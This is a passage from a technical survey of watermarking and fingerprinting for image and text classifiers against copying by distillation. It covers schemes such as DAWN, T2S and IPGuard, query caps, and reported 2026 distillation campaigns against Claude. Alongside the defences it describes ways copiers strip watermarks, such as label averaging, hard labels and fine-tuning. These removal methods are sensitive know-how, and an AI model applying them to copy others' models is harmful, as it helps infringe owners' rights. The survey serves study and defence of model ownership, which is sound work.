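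Shared neurons alone cannot explain the improvement, because distillation also removed the mark from the hyperdimensional classifiers, where the triggers and the task shared everything. Entanglement can work only if it changes the labels. For example, pulling stamped 1s towards the 9s may raise the probability of "9" for a plain 1, but Jia and colleagues did not measure such shifts.

### Why fewer than 100 queries can be enough

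The number of queries an owner needs depends on how far the suspect's rate is above an honest network's. Suppose an honest network with ten classes gives the chosen label to 10% of the triggers, and the suspect gives it to 18.74%, the lowest of the six rates above. Over 100 queries, the suspect's measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1874 × 0.8126/100), or about 3.9 percentage points. The gap of 8.7 points is therefore 2.2 standard errors, enough for 95% confidence. Jia and colleagues calculate that just under 100 queries suffice at this rate, and only 30 at any rate above 23%.

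At 95% confidence, one in 20 honest developers would face a false accusation. The owner can easily fix this by stamping more pictures, since a few hundred queries at the same rate would cut the risk to about one in a million.

The assumed 10% is harder to defend. Jia and colleagues treat it as a safe upper limit and often saw much lower rates in unmarked networks. But when Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the scheme on CIFAR-10 in *Class-feature Watermark*, unmarked networks gave the chosen label to 17.5% of the triggers. A suspect network at 18.74% would look ordinary against that rate, and if the owner kept 10% as the reference, more queries would only make a false accusation more likely.

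### Conflicting results for the same scheme

Later tests of the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10 disagree widely. Xiao and colleagues found the mark in 99.9% of the teacher's trigger answers, and adding it lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.6 points. They then made students with two extraction attacks, using 25,000 queries each, and found the mark in 99.7% and 99.3% of the students' trigger answers. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports full retention in the teacher, but only 15.0% in the student. Both tests used ResNet-18.

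The studies used different attacks and implementations, and the choice of queries alone can greatly change how much of a watermark survives. In one test, Mei and colleagues used the old logo mark without entanglement. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for CIFAR-10 photographs kept 1.2% of the mark, while one trained on 20 million synthetic images that a generator produced during the attack kept 84.8%. A high retention figure is therefore weak evidence for a scheme unless the copier sent ordinary inputs.

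### A periodic signal in the probabilities

Instead of hoping that a change inside the teacher will affect its answers, the owner can write the mark into the answers directly. Charette, Chu and colleagues, in *Cosine Model Watermarking against Ensemble Distillation* (2022), add a small wave to the probabilities. The key consists of a target class, a frequency f and a random direction v in the space of images. For each image x, the owner multiplies the pixel values by the entries of v and adds them up to get a single number, p = v · x. The probabilities then change as follows:

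target class: (q + ε(1 + cos(fp))) / (1 + 2ε)

every other class: (qᵢ + ε(1 − cos(fp))/(m − 1)) / (1 + 2ε)

Here q and qᵢ are the original probabilities, m is the number of classes and ε is the strength of the mark. The new probabilities still add up to 1. With ε = 0.05, an original probability of 60% for the target class becomes 63.6% at the top of the wave and 54.5% at the bottom. To anyone without v, this variation looks like noise. The owner also trains the network with the altered probabilities so that it can compensate for the disturbance.

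To test a suspect network, the owner sends it images that the copier probably used, which the service may have stored, and plots the suspect's predicted probability for the target class against p. The points form a wave if the suspect is a student of the marked teacher and show no pattern if it was not copied. The owner then fits the best cosine at each frequency and records its power P, which is half the reduction in squared error relative to the best constant. A peak at the secret frequency identifies the suspect as a copy. About 100 images were enough to detect a student of one teacher.

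Charette and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the power of the student's wave. The idea behind the lower bound is simple when there is only one teacher. Let E be the total squared difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the target class. Fitting a cosine is a projection, and a projection cannot increase distances, so

√(2P_student) ≥ √(2P_teacher) − √E

A student that closely matches the teacher's probabilities must therefore have the wave. But the bound concerns agreement with those probabilities, and a student can disagree with many of them and still name the right class. So the bound does not support the paper's further conclusion that a student which weakens the wave cannot perform well.

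The scheme's main advantage is against copiers who query several companies' models and train on the average answer. When N teachers' answers are averaged, the others outweigh a wrong label that only one teacher gives, but the wave remains at 1/N of its height. In tests on CIFAR-10, every marked teacher's accuracy was within one percentage point of the unmarked teachers' average. The wave separated copies from honest networks about as well as DAWN's deliberately wrong labels with one or two teachers, and clearly better with four or eight. With eight, the owner needed about 1,000 images and a stronger wave.

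### When the teacher returns only hard labels

A wave that moves the probability of "cat" between 54.5% and 63.6% does not change the answer "cat". If the service returns only the top class, the signal almost disappears, remaining only in images so close to a boundary between two classes that the wave changes the top class. A copier who receives full probabilities can get the same result by keeping only the top class. Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) acknowledge in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* that this erases their watermark.

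Their scheme applies the wave to text classifiers. Words have no pixel values, so the owner computes p from a random vector assigned to one word or word fragment of the input, and adds the wave to half of the answers. If the service releases hard labels, the owner draws each label at random according to the altered probabilities. For example, if the altered probability of "negative" is 70%, the service answers "negative" 70% of the time. A single label reveals little about the wave, but the average over many inputs follows it, and the student learns that average.

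This worked on all four tasks tested, including judging film reviews and tagging parts of speech. The signal-to-background ratio was at least 16.2 for students trained on drawn labels and at most 4.3 for honest networks and students of unmarked teachers.

Drawing labels makes the service less accurate. If a well-calibrated classifier gives its top class a probability of 90%, naming that class is right 90% of the time, but drawing the label is right only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. On film reviews, drawing labels lowered the teacher's accuracy from 92.8% to 88.4%. Accuracy was 92.5% when customers received the altered probabilities and took the top class themselves. On the part-of-speech task, where the classifier presumably gave its top class a higher probability for most inputs, drawing labels lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. A copier might also send each sentence several times and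 keep the most frequent answer, unless the owner fixes the draw for each input.

Hard labels are just as damaging to entangled watermarks. In tests by Mei and colleagues, the student's retention of the entangled watermark fell from 15.0% with soft labels to 0.6% with hard ones on CIFAR-10, and from 50.8% to 3.6% on CIFAR-100. This supports the view that the student learns the mark from the small probabilities in the soft labels. Even the logo mark had a retention of 34.7% on CIFAR-100 with soft labels, but none of it remained with hard ones.

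### Tuning the teacher against a simulated copier

Mei and colleagues designed T2S (short for "Tuning to Survive") to optimise directly what the other schemes hope for. The owner starts with a marked teacher and an unmarked network that plays the part of the student, and repeats these steps:

1. The simulated student takes one training step towards the teacher's probabilities on a batch of ordinary images.
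2. The owner measures the updated student's error on the triggers.
3. The owner works out, by differentiating back through the student's step, how the teacher's weights should change so that such a step would teach the student more of the mark.

The teacher's update combines this with the ordinary task:

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_mark/∂θ + α ∂L_task/∂θ)

where θ stands for the teacher's weights, L_mark is the simulated student's error on the triggers, L_task is the teacher's error on the task and μ is the step size. A large α, 50 for CIFAR-10, protects accuracy. Three passes through the data were enough. The triggers were 500 photographs with an added pattern that an unmarked network associates with trucks, all labelled "frog".

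The teacher lost 0.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its student gave the chosen label to 99.9% of the triggers after training on soft labels and 97.6% after training on hard labels, compared with 0.3% for unmarked networks. On CIFAR-100, students did so for 95.4% of the triggers with soft labels and 68.7% with hard labels. The mark survives even when the copier's architecture differs from the simulated student's. In a vision transformer, a very different type of network, retention on CIFAR-10 was still 80.5%. A student of the student also kept the mark.

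The hard-label result is the most surprising in this group. The copier queried the teacher with its own training images, so the teacher probably made few mistakes that could carry the mark. Perhaps the tuning makes the teacher mislabel some of these images in a way that points to the pattern. A single rule such as "this pattern means frog" contains far less information than 100 random labels, so a few systematic mistakes might be enough to transfer it. Comparing the marked and unmarked teachers' labels image by image would show whether this happens.

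### Three other recent designs

Xiao and colleagues use images from outside the task as triggers, rather than altered photographs. They take these images from many different classes and train the teacher to give them all the same label, which an unwatermarked network would be unlikely to do. Two extra loss terms make the network represent the triggers more like the task's own images and keep the triggers' representations close together after distillation. On CIFAR-10, the teacher lost 0.3 points of accuracy, and a student gave the chosen label to 91.3% of the triggers. With neither loss term, the figure was still 57.3%, so the choice of triggers accounts for much of the success.

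*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; a different Yang from the one behind ingrain) uses compression as the trigger. It removes fine detail from whole photographs, as JPEG compression does, and gives all the resulting images the same class label. Another loss term pulls together the network's internal representations of images with the same label. The triggers look identical to the original photographs. The CIFAR-10 teacher lost 1.7 points of accuracy, and distilled students kept the watermark at 94.5% with soft labels and 84.6% with hard ones.

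Many of ComMark's students were very poor copies, though. On traffic signs, one had 100% retention but an accuracy of only 4.7%, so it may have given nearly every image the chosen label. The CIFAR-10 student with soft labels is better evidence. It was right on 62.7% of the test photographs, so it can have put at most about 47% of them in the target class (the 10% that belong there and the 37% it got wrong). It put 94.5% of the compressed photographs there, so it did respond to the compression. But a copy with that accuracy is hardly worth stealing when the original reaches 88%. Customers' photographs are also often JPEG files, which might set off the trigger by accident.

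TwinMark, by Karim and colleagues, protects both services that return class scores and services that return an embedding, the list of numbers a network computes for an image before it decides on a class. The owner hides the same 64 bits in both outputs. For the scores, the owner adds a small secret code that differs from class to class, and reads it back from the average scores for each class. For the embeddings, the owner averages the products of pairs of entries over a fixed set of public images, and each bit is the sign of a secret weighted sum of those averages. An unrelated model should match about 32 of the 64 bits. Karim and colleagues chose a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, at which roughly 46 matches are enough to declare a copy.

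They trained teachers and students on CIFAR-100 ten times with different keys. The owner detected the mark in the scores in every student that imitated the scores, and the mark in the embeddings in every student that imitated the embeddings. Detection of each mark was at chance in students that imitated the other output. This is the most direct evidence in this group of experiments that a student inherits a mark only if it learns to reproduce the output that carries it. The marks lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points.

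| Design | Where the owner puts the mark | Teacher's loss (points) | Result after copying | What the copier has or knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-feature watermark | Foreign images treated as one class | 0.3 | 91.3% retention | Some task data for a later removal attack |
| ComMark | Compressed photographs | 1.7 | 94.5% (soft), 84.6% (hard), in weak copies | Not specified |
| T2S | A pattern, tuned against a simulated student | 0.5 | 99.9% (soft), 97.6% (hard) | That a mark exists, but not its form |
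| TwinMark | Class scores and embeddings | 1.3 | Detected in every student of the marked output | Neither the key nor the means of writing the mark |

The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for CIFAR-100. Karim and colleagues do not cover hard labels or copiers who probe for the key. They also note that rotating the embeddings defeats the owner's test and need not make the embeddings less useful.

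### Copiers who know the scheme

The usual standard in cryptography is to assume that an attacker knows everything about the method except the key. None of these four threat models gives the copier that much knowledge. Jia and colleagues came closer in 2020 by letting a copier know everything about the entangled watermark, including the trigger, except the source and target classes. This copier guessed a pair of classes and trained the student to separate them, reversing the sign of κ. Fashion-MNIST has ten classes and so 90 possible pairs, and a copier cannot easily tell which guess is right. But even a wrong guess cut watermark retention by about half, from 48.8% to 22.8%, and a correct one cut it to 6.3%.

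A copier also has the student's weights and can attack those. Xiao and colleagues devised an attack that heavily alters ordinary images, gives them random labels and fine-tunes the network on them. This scrambles the network's predictions in the regions where altered images tend to lie. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, the attack cut the entangled watermark in a marked teacher by 91 points and accuracy by only 0.5.

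Their own class-feature mark survived the same attack. A CIFAR-10 student still gave 79.3% of the foreign images either the chosen label or one other label that the attack tended to push them towards. Counting both labels is more lenient than measuring ordinary retention, but unmarked networks scored only 12% on this measure. The comparison still favours the new scheme, because the attack exploits a weakness that class-feature watermarks were built to avoid. A fairer test would use an attack designed to break up the artificial class.

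### Does retention have to cost accuracy?

Within a single scheme, changes that help the watermark survive distillation usually reduce accuracy. Raising λ in ingrain has both effects, and so does lowering α in T2S. When Zhao and colleagues increased the strength of their wave from 0 to 0.7, accuracy on film reviews fell by around 10 points.

Across schemes, higher retention does not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tried the soft nearest neighbour loss on their own foreign images and got 73.3% retention, with accuracy falling by 3.4 points. Their replacement, which rewards similarity between the average representations of the two groups, got 92.0% retention, with accuracy falling by only 0.2 points. So at least part of the drop in accuracy in earlier schemes came from a poor choice of loss function.

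An owner who returns soft labels need not lose any accuracy, because the probabilities can vary with the key as long as the largest one stays the largest. Zhao and colleagues recorded no accuracy loss on either of their word-labelling tasks for customers who took the top class. The probabilities do become less trustworthy, which matters if customers use them to decide, say, which cases a doctor should review.

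With hard labels, the owner has to change some answers, but can choose ones where the change reduces accuracy only slightly. If a calibrated classifier gives "cat" 42% and "dog" 38%, answering "dog" lowers the chance of being right by four percentage points. An owner who made such swaps on 5% of all inputs, with an average gap of four points, would lose 0.2 points of accuracy. Over 20,000 queries, that would produce 1,000 answers that depend on the key. Getting a student to turn those answers into a testable response is harder, and T2S is the only one of these designs that trains for it directly.

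If a watermark does not reduce the teacher's accuracy, a copier may also be able to remove it with little loss of accuracy, because the copier can discard whatever the task does not need. The loss depends on what the copier has. A copier with only the teacher's answers can train on hard labels. In tests by Mei and colleagues, this nearly eliminated the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10 but lowered the student's accuracy from 87.1% to 83.5%. A copier who also has true labels may lose no accuracy. When Mei and colleagues distilled the T2S teacher into a smaller network using true labels alongside the teacher's, watermark retention fell to 73.9%, and the student's accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than the teacher's.

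## Limits on the number of queries

Every label costs the copier a query, and some designers expected the number of queries to protect the owner where the watermark could not. They relied on four separate assumptions:

- Copying takes more queries than anyone could send. Molloy and colleagues argued this in defence of their logos, noise patterns and unrelated images.
- The owner can limit the number of queries. A limit per customer works only if copiers cannot open accounts at will. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, set no limit of their own, but they assume that the number of customers working together is "limited, e.g., a few tens".
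- The owner can recognise a copier's queries. PRADA, a detector that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, looks for customers whose queries do not follow the usual statistical distribution.
- Attacks that need very many queries can be ignored. Jia and colleagues left exact copying out of their analysis for this reason. Szyller and colleagues write of another costly attack that "even if effective, we do not consider it a realistic evasion strategy".

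### An estimate of 13.8 billion queries

According to Shafieinejad and colleagues, Molloy and colleagues based their argument on an earlier attack on a small network, which they said needed 100 queries per parameter. VGG-16, a common image classifier, has 138 million parameters. At 100 queries per parameter, copying it would take 13.8 billion queries, or about 160 days at a thousand queries per second.

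The attack comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues treated copying as a matter of solving equations for the teacher's parameters, the method described earlier for linear classifiers. Simple yes-or-no classifiers took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. Networks with a hidden layer took more, because the solver can settle on parameters that fit the equations only roughly. One such network had 2,225 parameters and sorted census records into five classes:

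| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement with the teacher on test data | Agreement on uniformly random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Five queries per parameter were enough for a nearly perfect copy, so the figure of 100 must have another source. It may be the further attacks by Tramèr and colleagues that *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) mentions, which needed up to 100 times more queries than solving equations. A copier who receives only hard labels would similarly need more queries, since a hard label gives an inequality instead of an equation.

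Even with 5 instead of 100, the estimate would be too high, because these attacks aim to match the teacher on all inputs, including random ones. Someone who wants a working classifier needs a match only on ordinary inputs, which takes fewer queries. In the first row of the table, the copy agreed with the teacher on 98% of the test data with half a query per parameter.

### Why learning a task takes fewer queries

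To recover every parameter, a copier needs at least as many independent equations as there are parameters. A soft label over ten classes gives at most nine, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the tenth follows from the others. For a given number of classes, the minimum number of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The number of examples needed to learn a task depends mainly on features of the task, such as the number of classes, the variety of pictures in each class, and the accuracy the student has to reach. Making the network larger does not make a task such as telling cats from dogs any harder. Many settings of a large network's parameters give the same answers to ordinary inputs, and the student only has to find one of them.

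A network the size of VGG-16 does not need 100 labels per parameter, or 13.8 billion labels, to learn its task. The original VGG-16 was trained on ImageNet, which has only about one training photograph for every 108 of the network's parameters.

Even the 2016 paper contains a counterexample. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model with 412,160 parameters using 41,216 queries, or one for every ten parameters. The copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

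Shafieinejad and colleagues responded to the estimate of 100 queries per parameter with their own experiments. By that estimate, training a student from their network, which had more than a million parameters, would take over 100 million queries. Their students needed only 20,000 to 30,000 queries and lost the watermark.

### How many samples a copy needs

Lukas and colleagues measured how many photographs a copier needs for a student within five percentage points of the teacher's accuracy:

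| Task | Student | Photographs needed | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | about 20,000 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on other photographs | about 5,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet | Either | at least 500,000 | 500 |

Copying the CIFAR-10 teacher from scratch took one twenty-fifth as many queries as copying the ImageNet teacher, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. An estimate based on parameters would have ranked the two in the wrong order, since the CIFAR-10 teacher had about 36 million parameters and the ImageNet teacher about 26 million.

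Pretraining reduced the number of queries needed for CIFAR-10 but made no difference on ImageNet once the copier had more than 250,000 photographs. Better pretrained networks may reduce the number for ImageNet too. Lukas and colleagues cite work in which a network pretrained on 300 million images learned ImageNet from as few as ten examples per class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that would be 10,000 queries, if the teacher's labels work as well as true ones.

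These photographs came from the same distribution as the owner's training data. When Lukas and colleagues used a general photograph collection instead, they could not train an accurate ImageNet student. For specialised tasks, such as reading medical scans, a copier may run out of suitable images long before reaching the query limit.

### Making triggers out of the copier's own queries

DAWN accepts that a copier can collect enough labels and uses the queries to carry the mark. Szyller and colleagues designed it as a filter between the teacher and its customers. It works as follows:

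1. A customer sends an input. DAWN combines the input with a secret key in a cryptographic hash function, which produces 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key.
2. DAWN reads the first 128 bits as a number. If the number is below r × 2¹²⁸, where r is the share of answers to falsify, the input becomes a trigger.
3. For a trigger, the other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the largest probabilities in the teacher's answer, so that a wrong class comes out on top. Other inputs get the teacher's real answer.
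4. The owner stores each customer's triggers with their false answers and publishes a sealed record of them.
5. The copier trains a student on all the answers. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels, so the student learns the false ones too.
6. A trusted judge sends the triggers to a suspect model and counts how many of the false answers it gives.

The early trigger-set watermarks disappeared because the copier never queried the model with the triggers. With DAWN, the triggers are part of the copier's training set, so the student only has to memorise them.

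The number of triggers grows with the number of queries. If r is 0.5%, a copier who sends 20,000 queries receives about 100 false answers, while one who sends 2,000 receives about 10.

To calculate how much those triggers prove, Szyller and colleagues use a binomial sum. Suppose there are n triggers and m classes, and the judge accepts the claim if the suspect misses at most a share e of the triggers. An unrelated model that matches each false answer with probability 1/m then passes with probability

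P = Σᵢ C(n, i) × ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ × (1/m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i is the number of misses and runs from 0 to en, rounded down. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n, and the confidence in the claim is 1 − P.

With ten classes and e = 0.5, P is about 6 in 10²⁴ for 100 triggers but about 1 in 600 for 10. One in 600 might be good enough if the owner already suspects a particular customer. But if the service has a million customers and the judge compares the suspect with everyone's triggers, the suspect would match about 1,600 customers' triggers by luck.

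Szyller and colleagues therefore chose the number of triggers for a service with a million customers and a total error of at most 2⁻⁶⁴. This gave 109 triggers for ten classes, 47 for 43 classes and 27 for 256 classes. Dividing by the number of queries that known attacks need gives r:

| Teacher | Copier's queries | Answers falsified | Student's accuracy without DAWN | Student's accuracy with DAWN | Watermark retention |
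|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 25,600 | 0.426% | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 25,520 | 0.184% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 160,000 | 0.068% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 100,000 | 0.047% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 100,000 | 0.109% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Caltech-256 (objects), large network | 100,000 | 0.027% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

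The threshold was 50%, so none of the six students would pass as an independent model. The last three rows are better evidence because those students were useful copies. In the first three, the copier relied mainly on synthetic images, and two of the students performed poorly even without DAWN.

Honest customers receive false answers at the same rate as copiers, because DAWN cannot distinguish between the two. In the worst case in the table, about one answer in 235 is deliberately wrong. This loss of accuracy is small for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but harder to defend in a medical service.

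The assumed match rate of 1/m is cautious for an accurate ten-class classifier, which matches a false answer only when it makes a mistake. It may be too low for Caltech-256, where the teacher was wrong about a quarter of the time. DAWN shuffles only the most probable classes, so a false answer may be a plausible mistake, or even the right class if the teacher was wrong. If an independently trained model matched 5% of the triggers instead of 1 in 256, its chance of passing the test would rise from less than 1 in 10²⁶ to about 7 in a trillion. The test would still be reliable, but much less so than under the assumed rate.

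### What DAWN assumes about the copier

Szyller and colleagues assume that the copier has no expectation about the answer to any query and accepts every answer as true. A copier who already has a moderately good classifier could compare its answers with the teacher's and drop the photographs on which they disagree. That would remove most of the triggers, but also some correctly labelled photographs. Szyller and colleagues tested a different filter, which looks for unusual activity inside the trained student. It found only 27% of the triggers and wrongly discarded 26% of the good data.

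They also tested students trained in ways that discourage memorisation. One method, dropout, switches off random neurons during training. A small CIFAR-10 student trained with dropout kept 25% of 250 triggers, compared with 92% without it, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. Large students for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs memorised the triggers anyway. A large Caltech-256 student trained with dropout kept 36% of them, but it classified 59% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 73% for a student of a different design trained without dropout.

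In reply, Szyller and colleagues suggest tolerating a higher miss rate, such as 80%. With 250 triggers, about one in 600,000 unrelated models would pass this test. But they planned only 109 triggers for ten classes, which would raise the rate to about one in 900. At that rate, more than a thousand in a million customers would match by chance.

A copier can also discard a random part of the answers, then send extra queries to make up for the loss. There was no need to set this attack aside as unrealistic, because the evidence survives it. A copier who discards half of the answers still trains on about half of the triggers. If the student then gives the false answer to 50 triggers out of 100, it may narrowly fail a strict test, but luck cannot explain that many matches.

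### Repeated queries and averaged answers

A copier might send the same photograph several times to see whether the answer changes. DAWN gives the same answer each time, because the hash depends only on the input and the key. But changing a single pixel would change the hash, and a copier who got different answers to two almost identical photographs could discard both.

Szyller and colleagues therefore propose hashing a coarse description of the photograph instead of its pixels. The description records only whether each value in a middle layer of the teacher is above or below its usual level. Similar photographs should get the same description and so the same answer. In a test that made small changes to the pixels of handwritten digits, this worked for over 85% of the triggers.

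Lukas and colleagues defeated DAWN by making larger changes to the photographs. Their copier asks the teacher about several altered versions of each photograph, such as different crops, and uses the average of the answers as the photograph's label. Most versions get the teacher's real answer, which outweighs an occasional false one. The result suggests that DAWN's description of a photograph is less stable under such changes than the teacher's predictions are, contrary to what Szyller and colleagues had expected.

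Averaging was the only attack in the comparison that removed DAWN on CIFAR-10. With five versions of each of 20,000 photographs, it takes 100,000 queries. On ImageNet the copier didn't need averaging, because ordinary distillation removed the watermark. A student that learns from over a million photographs may memorise individual labels less closely.

The copier can also remove the triggers without sending the teacher any more queries. It trains a first student as usual, uses that student to label a fresh set of photographs, and trains a second student on those labels. The second student never sees DAWN's triggers during training, just as an ordinary student never sees an early trigger set. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the mark without hurting accuracy if the copier has unlimited suitable photographs, but they found that it fails when photographs are scarce. Limiting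 queries to the teacher can't prevent it, because the copier can query the first student without limit.

### Splitting the queries among accounts

The same input gets the same answer whichever customer sends it. Customers who pool their answers therefore train a student on the same triggers as a single copier would, but each customer holds only some of them. If ten accounts send 2,000 queries each and r is 0.5%, each account holds about 10 triggers.

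Because the judge tests each customer's triggers separately, Szyller and colleagues propose raising r in proportion to the number of accounts. For Caltech-256, 27 triggers for each of 35 accounts make 945 in 100,000 queries, so the owner would have to falsify just under 1% of all answers. They expect that requirements such as a verified phone number or credit card, and checks for accounts with similar addresses or query patterns, would keep the number of accounts low.

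In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, its family of language models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which someone who sends 25 messages a day would reach in less than four weeks. A per-account cap low enough to stop such accounts would also stop many ordinary customers.

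Use varied widely around the average. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged thousands of requests each. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

DAWN would protect an image classifier poorly against copiers organised in this way. At 670 queries per account and an r of 0.5%, each account would receive three or four false answers. To give every account the 109 triggers planned for ten classes, the owner would have to falsify about 16% of all answers. But the 16 million queries together would produce about 80,000 triggers, so an owner who could work out which accounts belonged together would have plenty of evidence.

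Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained of large-scale distillation in early 2026. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. A joint advisory from September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes requests spread over many providers and platforms, with software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

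These reports come from the companies that were copied and from their government. The Chinese embassy called the White House's version of the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The exchanges were with language models, so the number of exchanges cannot be compared directly with the number of labels for photographs. But renting thousands of accounts works equally well against an image classifier.

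The advisory also casts doubt on DAWN's assumption that copiers accept every answer as true. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the copiers check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. The agencies still advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly. These changes are meant to make the answers less useful for training, whereas DAWN's are meant to identify the student afterwards.

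### Recognising a copier's queries

PRADA tests whether one customer's queries fit a normal distribution. Szyller and colleagues, some of whom helped design it, concede in *DAWN* that it works only against synthetic queries. It cannot distinguish a copier who sends ordinary photographs from any other customer. Szyller and colleagues doubt that any general method can detect or prevent copying, so they chose to mark the student instead.

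Anthropic had more success by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt asking for careful data analysis are suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts, even though one such prompt is unremarkable. Anthropic used network addresses and other data attached to the requests to trace the campaigns to particular companies, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity.

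Detection didn't prevent the copying. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but counted over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Resellers also mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so blocking a whole group of accounts can cut off people who have done nothing wrong.

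### What a cap can still achieve

A cap forces the copier to open more accounts. If each account could send only 1,000 queries, the totals above would require:

| Aim | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with a pretrained student | 5,000 | 5 |
| Copy a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch | 20,000 | 20 |
| Copy an ImageNet classifier | 500,000 | 500 |
| Recover VGG-16 at 100 queries per parameter | 13.8 billion | 13.8 million |

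The cap on queries makes only exact copying of the teacher's behaviour infeasible. An exact copy would keep a trigger-set watermark, so the owner could recognise it, while copies that lose the watermark remain possible under the cap. Jia and colleagues therefore don't weaken their security claim by excluding exact copying from their analysis.

Caps are more useful against attacks that multiply the number of queries. Averaging over five versions of each photograph takes five times as many accounts as ordinary distillation. The attack that Mei and colleagues ran with 20 million synthetic images would need 20,000 accounts, though a copier who has real photographs doesn't need this attack.

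A cap also makes a watermark like DAWN's harder to verify, because it limits how many false answers a copier receives. A copier limited to 2,000 queries gets a worse student, but only 10 false answers at an r of 0.5%. An owner who wants both a low cap and a reliable test has to falsify a larger share of the answers. Szyller and colleagues avoid the problem by setting r according to the smallest number of queries that yields a useful copy. That number can fall, as the difference between 20,000 and 5,000 on CIFAR-10 shows, so an owner who assumed students trained from scratch would have too few triggers to test a pretrained one reliably.

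A cap is most likely to work for a specialised service that has a few customers, knows them by name and receives few queries from each. A limit of 100 queries a day would not affect a hospital that needs a second opinion on 50 scans a day, and a copier would find it hard to pose as hundreds of hospitals. Collecting 20,000 labels through one account would take 200 days at that limit, and the owner may have replaced the model by then. The owner would also have a record of who asked about which scans, which could help identify the copier even if the student retained no watermark.

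## Fingerprints that add nothing to the model

An owner has to change the teacher or its answers to get a watermark into a student. A fingerprint requires neither change, and it might also transfer more easily through the teacher's labels. This is because a model's characteristic behavior, such as which cats it mistakes for dogs, shows in its answers to ordinary photographs, while a watermark's trigger set can be unrelated to the task.

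A useful fingerprint is a behaviour that students inherit and independently trained models lack, and few behaviours meet both conditions. Every good classifier labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat", so a student's agreement with the teacher there doesn't show that it was copied. The teacher's answer to a picture of random noise may be unique, but a student trained on photographs is unlikely to learn it. The owner needs behaviour that differs from that of other good models and still shows in the teacher's labels for ordinary inputs.

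### IPGuard: images near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs for which its top two classes tie. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, fingerprint a network with 100 images close to this boundary and the class it gives each one. To make such an image, the owner starts from a photograph that the network puts in class i, picks another class j, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

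ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(maxₜ Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x))

Here Z stands for the logits, and t runs over all classes except i and j. The first term reaches zero once class j leads class i by k, and the second does so once no other class is ahead of i. The search then stops with an image that the network puts in class j, with class i close behind. A slight change to the weights can change that classification if k is too small, but too large a k places the image so far inside class j that unrelated models also put it there.

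The owner then counts how many of the 100 images a suspect model assigns to their recorded classes. On CIFAR-10, fifteen fine-tuned or pruned copies matched on 71% to 100% of the images, while none of 80 independent models matched on more than 9%. On CIFAR-100, copies matched on at least 99% and independent models on at most 2%.

Fifty of the 80 independent models had the teacher's architecture and differed from it only in how their training started. Their low scores protect honest developers, but also suggest that students may be hard to catch. The boundary near these images evidently depends on the random starting weights, and a student has its own. The student learns from the teacher's labels roughly where the boundary runs among the copier's photographs, but its own boundary can differ between them. Even small differences matter, because the recorded images are barely altered. On CIFAR-100,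 the average change works out at about 6 brightness levels out of 255 per colour value.

Cao and colleagues did not test distilled students but named distillation as a possible way to evade the test. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, tried distillation on CIFAR-10. Students matched 17.6% of the images and independent models matched 16.3%. A randomly chosen student outscored a randomly chosen independent model 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only ten models, that difference could be luck. The teacher's exact probabilities for photographs near the boundary could in principle carry this fingerprint, since they show how close each photograph is to a tie, but too little of it reached these students to be useful.

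### Conferrable adversarial examples

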